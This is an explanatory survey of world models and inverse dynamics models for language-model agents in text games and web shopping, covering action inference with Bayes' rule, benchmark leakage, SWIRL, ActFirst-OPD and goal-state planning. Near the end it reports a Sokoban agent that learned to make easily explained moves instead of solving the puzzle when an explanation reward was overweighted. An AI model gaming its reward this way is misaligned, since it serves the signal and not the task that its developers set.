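Suppose the true state has four facts: the mug is on the countertop, the mug is clean, the apple is in the fridge, and the fridge is closed. A prediction that swaps the mug and the apple uses nearly the same words, but only two of its four facts are correct. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so the score is 0.5. For WebShop, a program compares weighted fields such as product identifiers and prices.

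The paper's headline improvement of up to 206% over supervised fine-tuning comes from one unusually weak baseline. In ALFWorld, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.286, while a much smaller Llama model scored 0.815. Reinforcement learning without memory raised Qwen's score to 0.848, and adding memory raised it to 0.876. Memory helped more in WebShop, where it raised the same model's score from 0.664 to 0.799. This makes sense because a shop has many specific facts that a model can't infer from rules.

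These scores are for single predictions, so they don't directly show that long sequences stay accurate. Agents usually completed more tasks with MemWM than with a fine-tuned world model that had neither memory nor reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-8B choosing the actions, success rose from 51.4% to 55.6% in ALFWorld but fell from 20.6% to 19.9% on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. Memory may account for only part of these differences, because MemWM was also trained with reinforcement learning.

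### Shorter horizons

The simplest remedy is to predict only a few steps ahead and then replan from the real observation, as in model predictive control. With 79% accuracy per step and independent errors, both steps of a two-step prediction are correct 62% of the time, while all steps of a ten-step prediction are correct about 10% of the time. Prediction errors don't accumulate over the whole task, because each new plan starts from what actually happened. Chu and colleagues note that some model-based reinforcement learning methods similarly limit rollouts to lengths at which the model is still accurate.

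The best number of steps to predict ahead depends on the model. Mei and colleagues let agents look one to four steps ahead. With tutorials, success peaked at about three steps, while without them it stopped improving after two and then declined.

With a short prediction horizon, the agent has to act in the real environment between predictions, which is a problem if an action can't be undone. It may also miss delayed consequences. For example, if the agent picks the wrong shoe size early in a WebShop task, a two-step prediction may end before that mistake causes the purchase to fail.

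## How well can a language model tell which action caused a change?

Some changes in a text environment can result from any of dozens of commands, so even a perfect inverse dynamics model can't always be right. Few researchers have directly measured how often language models infer the right command in these environments. Most of the evidence is indirect or comes from models that work with images.

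### Bayes' rule and a drawer

One can write the joint probability of an action and the state that follows it in two ways:

p(a, s' | s) = p(s' | s, a) · p(a | s) = p(a | s, s') · p(s' | s)

The middle expression multiplies the world model by the policy. The last one multiplies the inverse dynamics model by the overall probability of reaching s'. Zhu accordingly describes all three models as conditional distributions derived from one joint distribution. Dividing by p(s' | s) gives Bayes' rule:

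p(a | s, s') = p(s' | s, a) · p(a | s) / p(s' | s)

An action's *posterior* probability is its *prior*, p(a | s), times its *likelihood*, p(s' | s, a), divided by a denominator that is the same for every action. The ranking of actions therefore depends only on how probable each action was beforehand (the prior) and how well it explains the new state (the likelihood).

Suppose a drawer is open and a player chooses among five commands. The priors and likelihoods below are invented.

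| Command | Prior | Likelihood of the drawer closing | Posterior if it closes | Likelihood of no change | Posterior if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close drawer | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| push drawer | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| wait | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| open drawer | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |
| take drawer | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the drawer closes, the products of prior and likelihood for the first three commands are 0.285, 0.0475 and 0.002. Dividing each by their sum, 0.3345, gives posteriors of about 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01. The drawer is equally likely to close after "close drawer" and "push drawer", so their posteriors differ only because their priors do.

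If the drawer stays open, any command that fails or does nothing could explain the result. The evidence nearly rules out the two commands that usually work, but it leaves the other three ranked by their priors. The best answer is "open drawer", only because this player often types it.

A perfect inverse model would therefore answer "close drawer" when the drawer closes and "open drawer" when nothing changes. It would be right 0.285 + 0.25 = 53.5% of the time. Training can't raise this limit, so a low score may be due to the environment rather than a weak model.

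The prior over actions is the policy of whoever produced the recording. If another player always typed "push drawer", the correct answer for the same closed drawer would be different. The world model wouldn't change, because the drawer responds the same way to both players. An inverse model trained on one agent's recordings may therefore do worse on another's, especially when the observations contain little evidence of which action was taken.

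### When the observations don't settle the question

An action is *identifiable* if the observations rule out all the alternatives. Chu and colleagues point out that inverse dynamics assumes a nearly unique action between two states, and that this assumption fails if the environment is random or several actions have the same outcome. In a text environment, there are several common reasons for failure:

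| Reason | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "close drawer" and "push drawer" | Knowing the player's habits |
| Failed commands | ALFWorld prints "Nothing happens" for many different mistakes | A more specific error message |
| Hidden effects | Choosing a size in WebShop can leave the visible page unchanged | A later page that lists the size |
| Changes the environment makes by itself | An ice cube melts while the agent reads a note | Knowing the environment's own rules |
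| Several actions between observations | The apple was dirty on the countertop and is now clean in the fridge | Observations from the steps in between |

Identifying the actions is especially hard when steps are missing, because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each one. If 13 commands would change something at each step, as in an average state of Zork I, there are 169 possible sequences of two such commands and 28,561 of four. Many end in a different state, but several may reach the same state through a different order or a detour.

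Later observations can help with hidden effects. An inverse model can use the rest of the recording, whereas a policy has to choose a command before the next observation arrives. Inverse models for video already use later observations, and *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (2025) cites their access to past and future frames as one reason they are accurate.

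The action that best explains a change may also differ from the one that caused it. If someone closed a drawer with the command "push drawer", the answer "close drawer" would be the best explanation but not the action taken. The difference doesn't matter for an agent learning to close drawers, but it would matter to an administrator trying to find out which of two scripts deleted a file.

Sometimes something other than the player's action causes a change. In Zork I, a thief appears at random and may steal a treasure while the player waits. A model given only the fact that the treasure is gone may infer that the player dropped it, even though the recorded command is "wait".

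### Replies that contain the answer

Many text environments repeat the command in their reply. After "clean apple 1 with sinkbasin 1", ALFWorld prints "You clean the apple 1 using the sinkbasin 1." A model can recover this command by copying words from the reply, even if it hasn't learned how cleaning changes the apple. Researchers call this *leakage*, because the test input contains the answer.

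Sometimes the game's response repeats the player's command in slightly different words. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) shows a step from Zork I in which the player types "move rug" and reads that "the rug is moved to one side of the room", revealing a trap door. Without the sentence about the rug, a model would have to infer that the newly visible trap door had been under the rug.

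The history can also reveal which action was taken. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to play games. The model writes a text summary of the state before and after each move, then scores how well each possible move explains the difference. Training rewards the model when the move it made scores higher than any alternative.

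The benefit depended on how much of the move history the model could read when it explained a change. With the full history, the agent succeeded in 39% of games of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and 40% of games of FrozenLake, in which the player crosses ice while avoiding holes. A comparable agent trained without the backward step succeeded in 41% and 43%, probably because a model with the full history can look up its last move instead of inferring it. Randomly hiding about a fifth of the recorded moves raised success to 50% and 59%, but hiding half of them lowered it to 33% and 38%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to worse planning by the agent. The best results, 58% and 75%, came from giving the scoring step only the two summaries. The summaries could still reveal the move, because the model that writes them has access to the move it made.

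### What would a fair test look like?

A test could remove the echo by discarding the reply and describing the state with neutral commands. Yao and colleagues added the output of "look" and "inventory" to each observation. With only that output, the model would read, for example, "the drawer is open" before the step and "the drawer is closed" after it. Commands such as reading a note would leave no trace in this output, so they would need a separate test.

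The tester can score equivalent answers fairly by running the inferred command from the original state and comparing the result with the recorded one. "Push drawer" then counts as correct whenever it closes the drawer. In the drawer example, a perfect model's score would rise from 53.5% to about 98%, and the remaining errors would come from the times when "close drawer" fails.

This rule is too generous when nothing changes, because any useless command passes. As with world models, evaluations should report results separately for steps with and without a change. They should also include a comparison with a policy that reads only the first observation. Someone who always guesses "close drawer" is right 30% of the time without looking at the outcome, and a short list of permitted commands makes guessing even easier.

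*Act First, Reason Later* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks inferred commands in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld by comparing the observation each command produces with the intended observation. The command doesn't have to match the recorded one. The paper uses these checks to guide training, not to measure inverse accuracy.

### Three ways to get an inverse model

The simplest way to have a language model identify the action is to write a prompt that leaves it blank. Zheng and colleagues' prompt contains the task, the history, the current and next observations, and the available commands, with "[MISSING CURRENT ACTION]" between the two observations. They tell the model that exactly one action separates the observations, so it shouldn't add a preparatory step. In WebShop, many searches can produce the same page, so they ask for the most likely query and tell the model to leave out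 price terms.

Zheng and colleagues used these prompts while training small Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. At each step, the model reads the next observation from a recording of a good attempt and infers a command that should produce it. If the command produces a different observation, the model chooses its own commands for the rest of the attempt. A larger model then teaches the smaller one how to reason and act in the situations reached this way.

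The trained models succeeded on 76.2% of ALFWorld tasks, averaged over the three model sizes, compared with 58.9% when the training omitted the recorded observations and the models chose commands directly. The differences were much smaller in ScienceWorld (22.7% vs. 19.6%) and WebShop (39.8% vs. 38.8%).

This suggests that even small models can use a target observation to find a helpful command, at least in ALFWorld, but it doesn't show how often they find the right one. An observation from a good attempt also reveals where a good player goes next, and the ALFWorld prompt has a place for the next observation but no instruction to hide the echo. Replaying the recorded commands instead of inferring them gave almost the same result in ALFWorld (75.9%), which would make sense if most inferred commands were correct.

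The second way is to fine-tune a language model on reversed transitions, in which the command comes last and only its tokens count in the loss:

L_inv(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁)

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this loss to screenshots in *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions*. They split recordings of desktop use into 320,000 transitions and train one model to predict both the action taken between two screenshots and the screenshot that follows an action. Neither prediction needs the task instructions, so aimless clicking could also provide training data. But a fine-tuned inverse model also learns which actions the recorded player tended to take. If most of the "Nothing happens" replies in its training data followed one particular mistake, it will learn to predict that mistake from that reply.

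The third way uses a world model and Bayes' rule without training an inverse model at all. A program inserts each permitted command into the world model's prompt, computes the probability of the real next observation o' given the history h, and ranks the commands by

score(a) = log p(o' | h, a) + log p(a | h)

An advantage is that the prior is separate from the likelihoods. If the player's habits are unknown, one can give every command the same prior and rank the commands by likelihood alone.

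The amount of computation grows with the number of commands, since the world model has to process the observation once for each. *Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games* (Tuyls, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports up to fifty valid commands per state in Zork I, which is manageable, but ScienceWorld has too many possible commands to score them all. Long observations, such as WebShop pages, are also a problem, because small errors in their token probabilities can add up to more than the difference the command makes to the observation's probability.

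### Inverse dynamics in early text-game agents

Researchers first used inverse dynamics in text games to help agents explore, before they used large language models as agents. Yao and colleagues started from an agent called DRRN, which uses small recurrent networks to turn observations and commands into vectors and learns to estimate the value of each command. They suspected that the agent was memorising situations without using the meaning of the text. To test this, they replaced its text encoders with a fixed random vector for each text, so that even two sentences differing by one word had unrelated vectors. The agent's average final score across 12 games rose from 21% to 25% of the maximum.

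Their remedy, INV-DY, adds a decoder that has to reconstruct the command from the vectors of two consecutive observations:

L_inv = −log p_d(a | g(f(o), f(o')))

Here f is the network that encodes an observation, g combines the two encodings, and p_d is the probability that the decoder gives the true command. Training minimises this inverse loss together with the usual loss for estimating values and a third loss for reconstructing a command from its own encoding. The inverse loss forces the encoder to keep the details that distinguish one command from another.

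The same loss is also used as a bonus reward, which encourages the agent to seek transitions whose commands the decoder can't yet identify. But a command that can't be identified from its result would keep earning the bonus. The experiments partly avoid this problem by offering only commands that change the game's state, which removes failed commands but not synonyms.

INV-DY's final scores averaged 23%, compared with 21% for DRRN. Its best result was in Zork I, where its highest score during training averaged 87 points over three runs. No run of the other agents exceeded 55. Yao and colleagues also reused the encoders trained on Zork I in Zork III, retraining only the part that estimates values. After 10,000 steps, this agent scored about 1 point out of 7, compared with 0.4 for agents trained on Zork III alone for 100,000 steps. Yao and colleagues didn't report how often the decoder recovered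 the right command.

In 2022, Tuyls and colleagues limited the inverse-dynamics bonus to part of each game. Their agent, XTX, first imitates its own most successful past attempts to get back to the edge of what it has explored. It then switches to a policy trained with the INV-DY losses and bonus. These are the average scores over the same 12 games, with fixed random seeds:

| Agent | Average score (% of maximum) | Zork I (points out of 350) |
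|---|---|---|
| DRRN | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| INV-DY throughout | 28.4 | 44.1 |
| XTX with random commands in the second phase | 49.2 | 34.1 |
| XTX | 56.3 | 103.4 |

In this comparison, INV-DY alone was no better than DRRN on average. Most of XTX's improvement came from returning to promising places before exploring. Replacing the random commands with the inverse-dynamics policy added another 7 percentage points and made a large difference in Zork I. But that policy also learns from the game's score, so the inverse bonus may not account for all of this gain. Tuyls and colleagues also tuned the size of the bonus separately for each game.

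### Is it easier to infer an action than to predict its result?

*Can VLMs Predict Future States?* (Qiu, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that identifying an action is easier than predicting its result. The study used vision-language models, which process both text and images. In the forward task, the model produces the next image from an image and a written action, such as an instruction to move an object. In the inverse task, the model describes the action that led from one image to another.

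Without further training, models were poor at telling real transitions from altered ones. Qiu and colleagues took 250 real transitions and altered the action or one of the images, then checked whether nine models gave the real version a higher probability. The models did so about half the time, no better than chance. When the altered version had a random action, the best model gave the real one a higher probability in 60% of cases.

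Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned two models, Chameleon-7B and Liquid-8B. On the inverse task, Chameleon's score for word overlap with the true action (ROUGE-1) rose from 0.09 to 0.45. On the forward task, the fine-tuned models still often failed to make the requested change or copied the original image. The researchers conclude that inverse dynamics is much easier to learn than forward dynamics.

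These scores don't measure the size of the gap, because one compares words and the other is GPT-4o's rating of an image. The forward model also has to produce a whole image, while the inverse model writes a short phrase. *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* gives the same explanation for video, where there are far fewer possible actions than frames. It cites a 2022 model that identified 90.6% of keypresses in Minecraft.

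Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ENACT*, made the two tasks more similar. In their forward task, a model receives a list of actions in a household simulator and puts shuffled images in the right order. In the inverse task, it receives the images in order and sorts the actions. A program accepts any order that is consistent with the evidence, so the model doesn't lose points when two answers are equally good. The table gives the percentage of neighbouring pairs in the right order:

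| Model | Forward, 3 images | Inverse, 3 images | Forward, 10 images | Inverse, 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 86.3 | 46.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1 | 87.9 | 37.0 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 20.2 | 28.5 |
| People | 93.6 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 96.3 |

Most models did better on the inverse task, especially with longer sequences, although a few did worse. People did about equally well on both, so the inverse task doesn't seem to be easier in itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models are better at reasoning about text than at imagining future images. It may also have helped that the test's "actions" are descriptions of visible changes, such as a hand now grasping a drill. The model has to match each description to a pair of images, but doesn't have to work out which command produced the change.

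In text, both answers are words, so the advantage of writing text instead of an image disappears. What remains is the uncertainty of the answer itself. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. Applying it to the two factorisations of the joint probability gives

H(a | s, s') − H(s' | s, a) = H(a | s) − H(s' | s)

The left side is the uncertainty of the inverse task minus that of the forward task. It is negative only if the action is easier to guess in advance than the next state. In the drawer example, the action has 2.17 bits of uncertainty beforehand and the next state has 0.92. Inferring the action leaves 1.36 bits of uncertainty, while predicting the drawer's state leaves 0.12, so the inverse task is harder.

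The inverse task is easier than the forward task when an agent opens an unfamiliar fridge or follows a link to a new page, because nobody can predict the contents but the command is usually obvious afterwards. The forward task is easier in ALFWorld when the world model knows the full initial state. A fine-tuned model then predicts almost every reply exactly, but nobody can tell from "Nothing happens" which invalid command came before it. Long, free-form actions are also hard to infer exactly, because thousands of different Python programs can leave a folder in the same state.

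Entropy describes a model that already knows the environment perfectly, so it doesn't show which task is easier to learn. *World Action Verifier* (2026) analyses learning in a simplified linear environment, where the inverse model has an advantage if it can identify the action from a small part of the state, the environment is noisy and training examples are scarce. Ambiguous actions reduce the advantage, particularly when a small error in the action would lead to a large error in the predicted state. The inverse model could have an advantage on web pages, because a click may change one line among hundreds. A short reply from a text game contains much less that the model can ignore.

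The advantage found with images remains a hypothesis for text, because none of these experiments made the comparison needed to test it. A test would have to use the same language model and the same transitions for both tasks, with echoes removed. It would also have to make the two scores comparable, for instance by having the model choose from equally long lists of possible commands and possible observations.

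## What can an agent do with inferred actions?

Many recordings show what happened but not the actions that caused it. For example, saved pages from a website may show an empty basket and then a full one, with no record of the click in between. An inverse dynamics model can infer the missing action, and the completed record can then be used to train a world model. Given a desired next observation, an inverse model can also suggest a command that would produce it.

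### Learning from recordings without actions

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving World Modelling with Latent Actions*, introduced SWIRL, which trains a world model p(s' | s, a) and an inverse model q(a | s, s') together. Its data are state-only: pairs of consecutive states, with the action between them missing. Each model provides the reward for training the other, in two alternating phases:

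1. **Training the world model.** The inverse model stays fixed. It reads a recorded pair and infers an action a. The world model then receives s and a and writes several predictions ŝ' of the next state. The reward for each is log q(a | s, ŝ'), so a prediction scores well if the inverse model can recover the action from it.
2. **Training the inverse model.** The world model stays fixed. The inverse model reads a recorded pair and proposes several actions. The reward for each is log p(s' | s, a), so an action scores well if it makes the recorded next state probable.

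Both phases use GRPO, which compares the rewards within each group of samples. Suppose a recording shows a dirty apple at the sink and then a clean one, and the inverse model infers "clean apple". With invented probabilities, the rewards might be:

| Model in training | Sampled output | Probability from the fixed model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The apple is clean. | 0.90 | −0.11 |
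| World model | The apple is in the sink. | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| World model | Nothing has changed. | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| Inverse model | clean apple | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| Inverse model | take apple | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| Inverse model | wait | 0.01 | −4.61 |

This only works if both models start out roughly right. Two models that had both swapped the words "clean" and "heat" would earn the same rewards as two that used them correctly, because the data contain no actions to check them against. So although SWIRL reduces the number of labels a model needs, it still starts with ordinary fine-tuning on labelled data. In the text experiments, Qiu and colleagues kept the actions in half of each environment's episodes for this fine-tuning and deleted them from the other half.

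### What the theorems show

One theorem concerns the world model's phase. It shows that the reward raises a lower bound on the *conditional mutual information* between the action and the predicted next state:

I(A; Ŝ' | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, Ŝ')

H is entropy, so the mutual information is how much the prediction reduces uncertainty about the action. The fixed inverse model supplies the actions, so training the world model can't change the first term. Training can increase the mutual information only by lowering the second term, which means making the predictions for different actions easier to tell apart. If a world model predicted "Nothing happens" after every command, the mutual information would be zero.

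However, predictions can be easy to tell apart and still be false. The reward in this phase never compares the prediction with the recorded next state. A world model could score well by repeating the command in its prediction, as in "You clean the apple", even when the command would fail. A penalty for drifting from the starting weights discourages this, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

The other theorem shows that the inverse model's phase raises a lower bound on log p(s' | s), the log probability of the recorded next state when the action is unknown:

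log p(s' | s) ≥ E[log p(s' | s, a)] − KL(q(a | s, s') ‖ π_ref(a | s))

The expectation E is over actions that the inverse model proposes. The first term favours actions that explain the change, and the second penalises departures from a prior over actions, π_ref. SWIRL uses the inverse model from before the phase began as this prior. The theorem assumes that the penalty has a weight of 1, but the text experiments used 0.1, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

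Each theorem covers one phase with the other model fixed, and the two phases improve different quantities. Neither theorem shows that alternating between the phases leads to the actions people really took.

### SWIRL in text environments

Qiu and colleagues tested SWIRL with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024. The scores below (ROUGE-L for ScienceWorld and Mind2Web, BLEU for StableToolBench) measure how closely the world model's predictions match the wording of the true next states.

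| Environment | Before training | After fine-tuning on labelled episodes | After SWIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 18.7 | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| Mind2Web | 18.0 | 49.0 | 49.1 |
| StableToolBench | 7.0 | 12.9 | 14.6 |

Almost all of the improvement in ScienceWorld and Mind2Web came from the labelled half of the data. There may have been little left to learn in ScienceWorld, but the Mind2Web score was still only 49. SWIRL made a clear difference only in StableToolBench, where the relative gain was 14%. Most of that gain came from two of the three groups of familiar tools, whose scores rose by about four points each. The score on unfamiliar tools rose from 14.9 to 15.6, and it didn't improve on a separate set of failures with unfamiliar tools.

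These measures are weak evidence of whether a prediction is useful. The BehR experiments showed that a predicted page can score higher on word overlap even when it leaves out the one product the agent needs. The text experiments also don't include a model fine-tuned on the second half with its actions restored, so they don't show how much of the benefit from those action labels SWIRL recovers.

A simpler method is to have the inverse model label the second half, then fine-tune the world model on the result. Qiu and colleagues tried this only with images. After 12,800 unlabelled examples, SWIRL's predictions scored 4.7 out of 10 with GPT-4o as the judge, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for two versions of the simpler method. They attribute the gap to fine-tuning, which forces the model to copy one description of a change when many are correct. Repeating SWIRL's two phases didn't always help. On a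 test of longer image sequences, the average score peaked at 1.89 after the first world-model phase and fell to 1.74 with further alternation.

The wording of the inferred actions matters if an agent will use them. In the image experiments, they averaged 16.8 tokens, compared with 7.2 for the human descriptions, and over 94% were distinct. The two models had therefore not developed a private code of short labels, which would have been an easy way to earn high rewards. But neither reward checks whether an environment would accept the action as a command. "Rinse the apple under the tap" explains why an apple is now clean, but ALFWorld accepts only "clean apple 1 with sinkbasin 1". Such descriptions may be good enough to train a world model, but a policy trained on them would produce commands that fail. Where the environment lists its permitted commands, restricting the inverse model to that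 list would avoid the problem.

### Steering towards a known next observation

Zheng and colleagues used inferred actions to speed up training. Their method, ActFirst-OPD (September 2026), is a form of *on-policy distillation*, in which a small student model attempts tasks and a larger teacher model scores every token the student generates. The student therefore gets feedback on the situations it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.

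The usual procedure is slow because the environment sits idle while the student reasons at length before each short command. When Zheng and colleagues timed Qwen3-1.7B in ALFWorld, reasoning took 81–95% of each turn. Leaving out the reasoning saves time, but the student repeats useless commands more often and completes fewer tasks per 100 steps.

ActFirst-OPD adds the next observation from a recorded good attempt to the student's prompt as a hint. The student infers the missing action from this prompt and answers with a bare command, which the environment runs immediately. In parallel, the student writes a full answer with reasoning for the same situation, without the hint. The teacher scores this second answer, but the environment never runs its command.

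After each command, a program compares the real observation with the recorded one. In ALFWorld, the two texts must match, apart from details such as spacing and capitals, and the lists of commands permitted next must match too. WebShop needs a looser rule because two sensible searches can return different pages. Different search results pass if they still include the product clicked next in the recording. These checks compare only what the environment displays, so they can miss differences in its hidden state.

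After a failed check, the student continues with its own commands, which gives it practice recovering from mistakes. When Zheng and colleagues ended attempts at the first mismatch instead, average success fell by 1.1 percentage points in ALFWorld, 3.1 in WebShop and 2.8 in ScienceWorld.

For an attempt of T turns, ActFirst-OPD could cut the time from the standard method's T · ℓ_full seconds to (T − 1) · ℓ_fast + ℓ_full, where ℓ_full is the time for a full answer and ℓ_fast is the time for a bare command. The full answers overlap, so only the last one causes a wait. With 30 turns, 5 seconds per full answer and half a second per command, the time would fall from 150 seconds to 19.5.

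This assumes that the hardware can process any number of requests at once. In practice, training was 2.3 times as fast in ALFWorld, 1.8 times in WebShop and 4.9 times in ScienceWorld, averaged over three student sizes. In a separate timing test with 16 tasks and at most 16 simultaneous requests, the new method was slower than the old one because it also generates the extra commands.

The results for the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, in ALFWorld show how much the hint matters:

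| Training method | Success rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 60.5% | 4.2 hours |
| Commands without reasoning or recorded observations | 44.4% | 2.3 hours |
| ActFirst-OPD | 68.6% | 1.9 hours |

Acting without reasoning saved time but lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points. Adding the recorded observations more than made up for this drop. It also saved a little more time, probably because the student wasted fewer steps. The hint mattered less for the 4-billion-parameter student. Including it raised that student's success rate from 75.4% to 82.6%, while standard distillation reached 79.9%. Each success rate comes from three evaluations of a single trained model, so these figures don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

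The speedups also exclude the time spent making the recordings. In ALFWorld, collecting candidate attempts took 8.5 hours on eight graphics processors, while the three students together saved about 7.4 hours of training on the same number of processors. In ScienceWorld, collection took 19.9 hours and the training time saved was about 26 hours. The recordings can be reused, and some came from published demonstrations or scripted solutions, which take less computing time to obtain.

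The recorded observations are available only during training. In the final tests, the student reasons before each command as usual, without being told what it should see next. The experiment therefore shows that inferred actions can help collect good training data. To plan with them in an unfamiliar task, an agent would have to come up with the next observation itself.

### Planning by describing the next state

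An agent can plan this way by describing a next state s' that would bring it closer to its goal g, then inferring the action that leads there. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, give a version of this factorisation for robots, which for a single step becomes

p(s', a | s, g) = p(s' | s, g) · p(a | s, s')

If the agent is at the sink with a dirty apple, the first factor might produce "the apple is clean" and the second "clean apple 1 with sinkbasin 1". The first factor contains no actions, so it can learn from state-only data. The second doesn't depend on the goal, so one inverse model can serve many tasks. The agent also doesn't have to predict the result of every possible command.

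Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) controlled simulated robots by generating a series of future states and inferring the action that leads to the first of them. Their method, described in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, outperformed existing methods of learning from recorded data. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (2023) applied the same idea to video frames. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counts this approach as one of the two main ways to generate actions with robot models that predict the future.

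This kind of planning is almost untested in text environments. The closest experiment is ActFirst-OPD, where the target came from a recording and was usually one command away. A target that an agent writes itself may be several commands away. For example, no single command puts the apple in the fridge from the sink, but an inverse model trained on single steps will still output one.

*Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) measured this problem in visual control tasks. When the target was five steps away, the inferred actions were less accurate in all four environments than always guessing the average action. They were even worse when the target was ten steps away.

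### A gamble that wins once in a hundred tries

Even a perfect inverse model can give bad advice when the outcome depends on luck. Suppose a player in a text game needs a silver key and has one coin. A slot machine takes the coin and pays out a key once in a hundred tries. A shop to the east sells the same key for one coin. The agent describes the next state it wants as "you have the silver key" and infers the command:

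| Command | Probability that it produces the key | Probability that it was the command, given that the key appeared |
|---|---|---|
| pull lever | 0.01 | 1 |
| go east | 0 | 0 |
| wait | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is the world model's prediction and the last column is the inverse model's. Bayes' rule gives

p(pull lever | s, key) = 0.01 · p(pull lever) / (0.01 · p(pull lever) + 0) = 1

The prior cancels out, so the answer is the same no matter how rarely players gamble. The agent pulls the lever, and 99 times in 100 it loses the coin it would have used to buy the key.

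The inverse model's inference is correct, because whenever a key appeared in one step, someone had pulled the lever. But the agent needs to know what will happen if it pulls the lever, which the inverse model doesn't predict. The factorisation is also correct, as long as its first factor gives the probability that each state comes next. The error comes from replacing that probability with the state the agent wants, which treats a chance outcome as something the agent can choose.

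*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves a related result: an agent that learns which actions preceded a wanted reward or goal can reach it reliably only if knowing that an attempt succeeded doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment did along the way. The slot machine breaks this condition because it pays out on 1% of all pulls but on 100% of the pulls that produced a key.

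Paster and colleagues show how copying successful attempts can fail, using a game in which one action always earns 1 point and two others are gambles. Among recorded attempts that earned 1 point, a third had done so through a gamble that loses 2.5 points on average. An agent that copies these attempts gambles a third of the time and averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17 points. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. They solved this by grouping similar attempts and training the agent on each group's average reward, which includes the losses. Their agent then always chose the safe action.

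Planning by describing the next state has the same weakness in practice. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) notes that Ajay and colleagues found that using inverse dynamics helped when the environment was deterministic, but that the advantage disappeared as they added randomness.

Many text environments are deterministic, but missing information causes the same problem. An agent looking for an apple might describe its next observation as "You open the fridge 1. In it, you see an apple 1." The inverse model will correctly infer "open fridge 1", although the apple may be in any of ten cupboards. In WebShop, an agent might describe a page that confirms a perfect purchase. The obvious action to infer is clicking the buy button, but that won't lead to the described page if the agent has chosen the wrong size.

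### Checking the action with a forward model

The agent can fix this by having a world model predict what an inferred action will do before carrying it out. The agent describes a target, infers one or more commands, and rejects any that are unlikely to produce the target. In the gamble, the world model gives the key a probability of 0.01, so the agent rejects the lever and tries another target, such as being in the shop. The agent needs to run the world model only on the commands that the inverse model suggests.

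This check needs probabilities, because a single prediction leaves out the less likely outcomes, such as losing the coin in a machine that pays out 60% of the time. Whether the agent can recover from a failure also matters. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can cross a patch of ice or take a longer, safer path. An agent that has fallen on the ice may be closer to the goal than one on the longer path, so a score based on distance ranks the fall higher, even though the fallen agent will never reach the goal.

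The evidence for combining forward and inverse models in this way comes from visual tasks and simulated control, not from text environments. The most direct support is from *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning*. The inferred actions in that paper were inaccurate, but they were good starting points for a planner that tested and improved them with a forward model. Using them raised the planner's average success rate from 61.5% to 73.0%.

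*World Action Verifier* uses the check to decide which data to collect. A model that can learn from videos without action labels proposes several possible future states. An inverse model infers an action for each, and the world model predicts where that action would lead. The agent carries out the action whose predicted result differs most from the proposed state, because the world model's predictions probably need the most improvement there. Across nine tasks in grid games and simulated robot manipulation, this made learning about twice as data-efficient and improved the resulting policies by 22%.

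Starting with the world model would be less reliable, because with few labelled examples it is often the weakest of the three and may predict impossible states. The inverse model's answers for such states would mean little. Like WorldLLM's explorer, the agent could still get stuck on random events, such as the slot machine's payouts.

Liu and colleagues, whose game-playing agent earns a reward when its own move best explains the observed change, apply the inverse model after the action instead of before it. If v(a) is action a's score as an explanation, the reward is

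r = (v(a_taken) − highest v among the other actions) / (range of possible scores)

Across four visual tasks, including Sokoban and a simulated robot arm, adding the backward step raised average success from 56% to 76%. When the agents with and without this step also received feedback from another language model on each turn, the step raised average success from 71% to 81%.

Most of the benefit came from using the score as a reward in training. When Liu and colleagues used it only to reject actions at test time, which is closer to the repair for the gamble, success improved by about 5%. Giving the reward too much weight in training cut the success rate in Sokoban from 58% to 29%, because the agent learned to make moves that were easy to explain instead of moves that solved the puzzle. The reward also wouldn't discourage gambling. After a losing pull, "pull lever" is still the best explanation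 for the missing coin, so the agent would earn the reward even when it lost.

Ruan and colleagues tested whether agreement between predicted and real outcomes indicates that a robot will succeed. They used two existing robot models, one of which predicts future images and then infers the actions. A randomly chosen successful attempt had a higher agreement score than a failed one about 88% of the time for that model and about 77% of the time for the other. Both figures leave out tasks in which failures had the higher average score.

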